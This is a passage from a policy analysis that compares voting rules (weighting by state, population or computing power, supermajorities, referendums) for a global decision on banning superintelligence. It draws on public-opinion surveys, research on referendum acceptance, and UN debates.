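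International surveys ask about AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that majorities in most of them expect AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, and reports that opinion divides more by geography than by ideology.

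These answers are mostly about tools people already use. Someone who likes a translation app might still refuse a 5% chance of extinction. But if the regional pattern held for superintelligence, support for a ban would be lower worldwide than in the United States.

The choice of weights would then matter a great deal. Europe's 743 million people have 43 votes in the General Assembly, while Southeast Asia's 700 million or so have 11. If Europe's governments voted for a ban and Southeast Asia's voted against it, Europe would win by almost four to one with one vote per state, but the two regions would nearly cancel out if votes were weighted by population. A referendum with similar turnout in both regions would also give them nearly equal weight, but neither would vote as a bloc.

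### When a government votes against its public

The United States opposed the scientific panel in February, while 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These positions can be compatible, because the panel assesses research and doesn't set standards, and a voter could want American inspectors but distrust the UN. Still, the government might well vote against a prohibition on superintelligence that most Americans would support.

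If 58% of Americans favoured the prohibition and their government voted no with a population weight of 349 million, it would cast about 202 million people's votes against their wishes. Those people would make up only 2.4% of a worldwide count. If votes were weighted by computing power, the US government's choice would decide the result.

Governments can also reverse their positions quickly. Mills recounts that in March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. Within two years, after a change of president, the United States was contesting the appointment of the scientific panel. A verdict on superintelligence could similarly depend on whether the vote came before or after an election.

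Outside the United States, there is often little evidence of what the public wants. Mills reports that the United States, China and Britain all declined to sign the September 2026 call for human control of AI. Chinese survey respondents are generally optimistic about AI, but that doesn't show whether they would accept superintelligence, so we can't tell from these surveys whether their government's refusal matched their views.

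### The rules compared

The final table assumes that everyone votes, unless the rule specifies otherwise. The blocking groups come from arithmetic and recorded voting weights. Results are labeled "measured" where pollsters asked a similar question, and "inferred" where they rest on governments' conduct or on how hard the threshold is to reach.

The inferences assume that the US government would vote to permit superintelligence and against prohibiting it, since it has rejected international governance of AI and opposed even a panel with no power to regulate. They make no assumption about China's vote. More than 160 states have supported UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so a simple majority of states might also vote to prohibit superintelligence. But those resolutions weren't binding, and only 22 leaders and ministers signed the September call, which was for much less than a ban. A two-thirds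 majority for a binding prohibition therefore looks doubtful. So does a two-thirds majority for permission, because most governments would be accepting the risk without having a leading AI industry of their own.

| Rule | Smallest blocking group | Motion to permit | Motion to prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of states | Any one state | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| Consensus of states | Any one state that objects openly | Probably fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
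| Simple majority of states | 97 states | Uncertain | May pass (inferred) |
| Two thirds of states | 65 states | Probably fails (inferred) | Probably fails (inferred) |
| Simple majority, weighted by population | The 7 most populous states | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Two thirds, weighted by population | India and China | Depends largely on India and China (inferred) | Depends largely on India and China (inferred) |
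| Square-root weights, threshold of 55.5% | About 30 of the most populous states | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Double majority on the EU model | India, China and two other states | Probably fails (inferred) | Probably fails (inferred) |
| 85%, with IMF weights | The United States | Probably fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| Simple majority, weighted by AI computing power | The United States | Passes (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
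| The United States and China must both agree | Either country | Depends on China (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| Votes weighted by years of life at stake | Depends on voters' ages and the estimated risk | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Worldwide referendum, simple majority | Half of those voting | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| US referendum, simple majority | Half of those voting | Fails while safety is unproven (measured) | Passes against unregulated building, fails against mandatory standards (measured) |
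| US referendum, two thirds | One more than a third of those voting | Fails while safety is unproven (measured) | Too close to call against unregulated building, fails against mandatory standards (measured) |

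## Which rules would governments and the public accept as fair?

A person can think a voting rule is fair, refuse to accept the result when their side loses, and still obey the law that follows. A ban on superintelligence depends most on compliance, since one government that breaks it could put everyone at risk. But a government could more easily justify breaking the ban if people thought the vote was unfair.

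Surveys can measure what people think of a rule and whether they would accept losing under it, but we can only tell whether governments comply by what they do after the decision. The best surveys are about joining the European Union, merging two Finnish municipalities and reforming the UN, where much less is at stake than in a verdict on superintelligence.

### When do the losers accept a referendum?

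*How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result* (Arnesen, 2019) describes an experiment on whether people thought Norway's government should follow the result of an imagined referendum on EU membership. The majorities were 51%, 55% or 70%, and turnout ranged from 33% to 85%, according to *Only losers use excuses?* (Karv and Strandberg, 2023). The share of people who thought the government should follow the result ranged from about a quarter to almost everyone, depending on the majority, the turnout and whether their own side had won. Losers needed a larger majority than winners before they accepted the result.

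Arnesen suggests that people treat a large majority and high turnout as signs of what their community really wants. Politicians who win narrowly tend to give the margin less weight. After a close victory in Turkey's 2017 constitutional referendum, President Erdoğan said it didn't matter whether you won 1-0 or 5-0.

In March 2019 Korsholm, a Finnish municipality of about 19,500 people, held an advisory referendum on merging with the neighbouring city of Vasa. The merger lost by 61.2% to 36.8%, on a turnout of 76.4%. In November 2020 Karv and Strandberg asked residents how large a majority had to be before politicians were morally bound to follow it. About 40% of the losing side gave answers under which the actual result was not binding. This includes the roughly 16% who said no majority would ever be binding, so about a quarter of the losing side might have accepted a larger one. Only about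 a fifth of the people surveyed replied, and those still angry about the merger may have been more likely to do so.

Karv and Strandberg also cite research finding that two thirds of the losing side in the Brexit referendum refused to accept the result. That side had 48% of the vote, so nearly a third of all voters rejected the outcome. The higher figure fits Arnesen's finding about narrow majorities, although the two studies used different questions.

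These results seem to favour requiring a supermajority to permit building superintelligence, because some losers accept a result more readily when the majority is larger. But a supermajority rule can also create more losers. Suppose 60% vote for permission, and 40% of whichever side loses reject the result. Under a simple majority rule, permission passes and 16% of all voters reject the result. Under a two-thirds rule, permission fails, the 60% lose, and 24% of all voters reject the result. If the rate among opponents stays at 40%, fewer voters reject the result under the two-thirds rule only if less than about 27% of the defeated supporters do.

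That could happen, because people seem to accept a status quo they oppose more easily than a change they oppose. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* found this in experiments with 17,956 people in six European countries. *The Status Quo Bias in Referendums* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2019) lists the countries as France, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) again found effects of majority size, turnout and status quo bias, this time in seven countries. If a ban is in force, people who want to build superintelligence may therefore accept keeping the ban more easily than people who fear superintelligence would accept lifting it. But in the Norwegian experiment, the winning side always had most of the votes. Supporters who won 60% of the vote and still lost to a minority might be much angrier.

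A minimum turnout might reassure the losing side, but it would also give people who expect to lose a reason to stay at home. Suppose a referendum needs half the electorate to vote, and 45% want permission while 30% oppose it. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 75% and permission wins. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 45% and the vote is void. In a worldwide referendum, a government could produce the same effect by keeping its polling stations closed.

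Acceptance would probably be lower for a verdict on superintelligence than it was in these cases. Norway could have joined the European Union and later left, but people who lost a vote on whether to permit superintelligence might expect to die as a result. Finns also trust their politicians more than most Europeans do, and the losers in Korsholm lived near the winners. Even so, 40% of those losers rejected a clear defeat over a municipal merger. A majority made up largely of foreigners would have a harder time persuading the losers of a vote on extinction to accept the result.

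The councillors in Korsholm also had to decide whether to comply with the referendum vote against the merger. They rejected the merger, but 19 of the 43 voted for it, three short of a majority.

### What kind of global authority do people want?

In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera tested nine features of the UN, including who sits in its main bodies, who has a veto and which decisions are binding. In 2019 they asked 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between versions of the UN with different combinations of features. The choices show how much each feature raises or lowers a version's appeal. The respondents came from opt-in online panels that matched each country's population by age, gender and region, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *Global citizens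 want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*.

In all six countries, the least popular option was to make decisions binding only on states that accept them. People preferred binding decisions, including on important economic and environmental matters. This is encouraging for a global verdict, because a ban that bound only the states that accepted it would be useless. People also favored adding a second chamber of directly elected representatives.

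But the same people didn't want to abolish vetoes. Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* found that Chinese, Russian and American respondents tended to support their own countries' vetoes on the Security Council, while people in Argentina, India and Spain were much less keen on them. Both groups also favoured giving vetoes to other important countries, which would make it harder to reach the binding decisions they wanted.

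Ghassim and colleagues also found that people's preferences depended partly on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. An American and an Indian might each choose the rule that suits their country and call it fair. The survey answers also had no consequences for respondents, and someone who supports binding UN decisions in general might feel differently after one goes against them.

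A larger survey shows how much the wording matters. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) questioned more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned respondents to groups, asking one only about a "world government" and telling the others that it would be democratic, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change and peace, or both.

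The vague version of the world government proposal lost when the researchers gave each country equal weight. Large majorities supported the more specific versions, except in the United States, where no version won a majority. Support for a democratic world government limited to global issues averaged 75% in countries that are not free or only partly free and was lower in free countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*. People in free countries may fear losing rights they already have.

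The vague version failed only if countries counted equally, because support was higher in more populous countries. So the result of a global poll on how to count votes could depend on how the organisers counted the responses. The American result matters most for superintelligence, since a ban can't work without the United States. But a world government with power over war and poverty is a much bigger step than one vote on one technology, so Americans who reject a world government might still accept the vote.

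*Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) surveyed people who work with international organisations for their opinions of 49 of them. In Forethought's summary, organisations with consensus rules were rated lower for solving problems, while those that let groups other than governments take part were rated higher for legitimacy. Organisations that used diplomacy based on reasoned discussion were rated higher for both. These are correlations, so organisations with harder problems may be more likely to use consensus. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, a survey experiment, warns against tracing legitimacy to any single quality. An agency that used a fair threshold but relied on secret or biased safety tests would probably not keep public trust for long.

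### What have governments said about who should decide?

At the UN in September 2026, governments disagreed about whether to control AI collectively. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) reported that he promoted "super intelligence". Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to ask for "responsible pacing", according to Aguirre, but he had no power to impose it. Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models. None of these positions amounts to support for a global vote on superintelligence.

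The February debate on the UN's scientific panel says more about whom governments want to include. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records these positions:

- The United States objected on grounds of sovereignty. It said the UN shouldn't try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.
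- The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI.
- China, speaking for itself, wanted the panel to help countries build up their own abilities and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.
- The European Union and 15 other countries, among them Canada, Israel and South Korea, called the panel's scientific excellence and independence essential to its legitimacy.
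- Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreements between members.

The Group of 77's demand fits one vote per state, or a separate majority for developing countries like the one in the Montreal Protocol. China's position fits these too, but the Chinese government might prefer a veto when its own AI industry was at stake. The EU is mainly concerned with who certifies the science, so it might accept any of several voting rules if it trusted the panel. Spain argued that no state could build the necessary rules by itself. All these speeches were about a panel that writes reports, and governments share that kind of influence more readily than control over their own industries.

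### Could a billion people take part in the discussion first?

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes consulting the public in three stages. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. Within months, AI systems would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI that keeps regional differences visible. In the second, people would discuss the draft online in conversations moderated by AI systems. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

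Companies have already run smaller international consultations. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. Both show that the technology works, but neither company asked participants whether it should be allowed to stay in business.

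Landemore admits that the users might not represent humanity. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, or about 11% of the world's people. If 60% of them would permit superintelligence but only 40% of everyone else would, worldwide support would be 42%. A consultation of users would show 60% support, however many of them took part. The systems that summarise the answers are also biased. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared.

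Landemore's defence is that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. That argument works for a draft that people can revise, but not for permission to build something that might kill them before they can revise it. Companies that hope to profit from superintelligence also shouldn't run the consultation that decides whether they may build it. The first stage would be more useful for drafting questions and finding out which conditions people care about. The global assembly, which she wants the UN to convene, could then hear evidence and advise voters.

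The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but still face consequences for ignoring. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chips. This threat would work better on most countries than on the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

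### Who would accept each rule?

Governments have accepted unequal votes when an organisation offered them something in return. Forethought notes that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to ITER, a project to develop fusion power, where the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. But many ITER decisions require unanimity, and a government that dislikes one of the other decisions can leave without fearing for its people's lives.

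Voting rules are also easier to accept when the body using them has limited powers. Technical unions of the 19th century were among the first international bodies to adopt majority voting. Their work was narrow, and the experts who ran them were more willing than diplomats to accept being outvoted. A body that set testing standards might win similar acceptance, but one that could permit superintelligence would have far more power.

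The entries below are inferences from the surveys and from governments' speeches and past conduct. They concern opinions of the rule itself rather than the result of a vote, because almost any government would like a rule better after winning under it.

| Rule | Who would probably accept it | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or consensus | Governments that guard their sovereignty, and anyone happy with the default | Large majorities that a single country could block |
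| Simple majority of states | Small states and much of the Group of 77 | The United States, other populous countries and the losers of a close vote |
| Two thirds of states | Many UN members, who already use it for important questions | The United States, and supporters of a motion that wins 60% |
| Votes weighted by population | India, and perhaps China | Small states, and the United States with 4.2% of the votes |
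| Double majority of states and people | EU members, and perhaps both small and very large countries | Medium-sized countries, and the United States because it could not block a motion alone |
| The United States and China must both agree | Possibly both governments | Most other governments, and people who want elected representatives |
| Votes weighted by computing power | The United States | Almost everyone else, including China |
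| Votes weighted by years of life at stake | People whose weight would rise | People whose weight would fall, and anyone who thinks lives count equally |
| Worldwide referendum | Many members of the public | Governments that don't hold free elections, and the US government |

The two-thirds rule probably has the widest support among governments because they know it from General Assembly resolutions, but countries can ignore those resolutions. The United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority, where a two-thirds vote could have had consequences for its companies. A rule that both the United States and China accept would make compliance more likely, while a rule that gives everyone else a say would look fairer to most of humanity. Requiring American and Chinese agreement as well as two thirds of states would meet both demands if the vote were on permitting superintelligence. But if the vote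 were on a ban, either country could block it and keep building.

Governments that accept a rule as fair might still not comply with it, because an outvoted country might gain by cheating, as in Maggi and Morelli's model. A government could sincerely accept a rule in 2027 and still break it in 2030 if it came to believe that a rival was about to build superintelligence.

### How can countries choose a rule when they know whom it favours?

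Buchanan and Tullock's approach depends on people not yet knowing which side they will be on, but governments drafting a rule for superintelligence can already guess how most of them would vote. They could recover some of the uncertainty by fixing the rule before a scientific panel reports on whether anyone can control superintelligence. A reassuring report might turn some opponents into supporters, and an alarming one might do the reverse. The same rule could cover later votes on inspections, safety conditions and stopping a project, where alliances might differ. But this wouldn't help with governments whose interests no report would change, such as the United States, which would still know that it leads in computing power.

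Another method adapts the way two children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Supporters of building name a percentage, and opponents decide whether permission or prohibition needs that share of the vote. If the supporters name 40%, the opponents apply it to prohibition, so permission needs more than 60%. If the supporters name 60%, the opponents apply it to permission. The supporters do best by naming 50%, so the method always leads to a simple majority. Opponents who think a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal would object that a simple majority treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

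Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules would survive a vote on the rules themselves. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes under that rule to replace it. In their model, people who expect to support future proposals for change often want a low threshold, and those who expect to oppose them want a high one.

In a hypothetical body of ten countries, four want a threshold of six votes, three want eight and three want unanimity. Each country prefers thresholds closer to its favourite.

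| Current threshold | Countries that want it lower | Countries that want it higher | Votes needed to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Voted out |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 | Stays |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 | Stays |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 9 | Stays |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 | Stays |

A simple majority of countries would vote to abolish simple majority rule. Unanimity would survive even though seven of the ten countries dislike it, so self-stability doesn't make a rule fair or popular. Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. If six votes were always enough to change the threshold in this example, only a threshold of eight would survive. Its survival is a better sign of agreement, because no majority wants to raise or lower it.

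This test can't single out a threshold for a one-time vote when every country already knows its side. Suppose six of the ten countries want permission and four don't, and each cares only about winning. If the threshold is seven, the six supporters want to lower it but are one vote short. If it is six, the four opponents want to raise it but are two votes short. Every threshold above half is then self-stable, so whoever sets the initial threshold decides the result.

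A treaty's first threshold has to be acceptable to the countries the ban needs, since each can refuse to join. Those countries could also fail to agree on a threshold, as the members of the climate convention have since 1995. The General Assembly could avoid that deadlock because a simple majority can add a new category of question to those that require two thirds. But if most members already wanted to permit building superintelligence, they would have no reason to make permission harder to get. If most opposed it, they could add the requirement to guard against a later change of opinion, though a later majority might try to remove it. A treaty could prevent this by also requiring two thirds to change the threshold, but the countries would have to agree to that before supporters of building had a majority.
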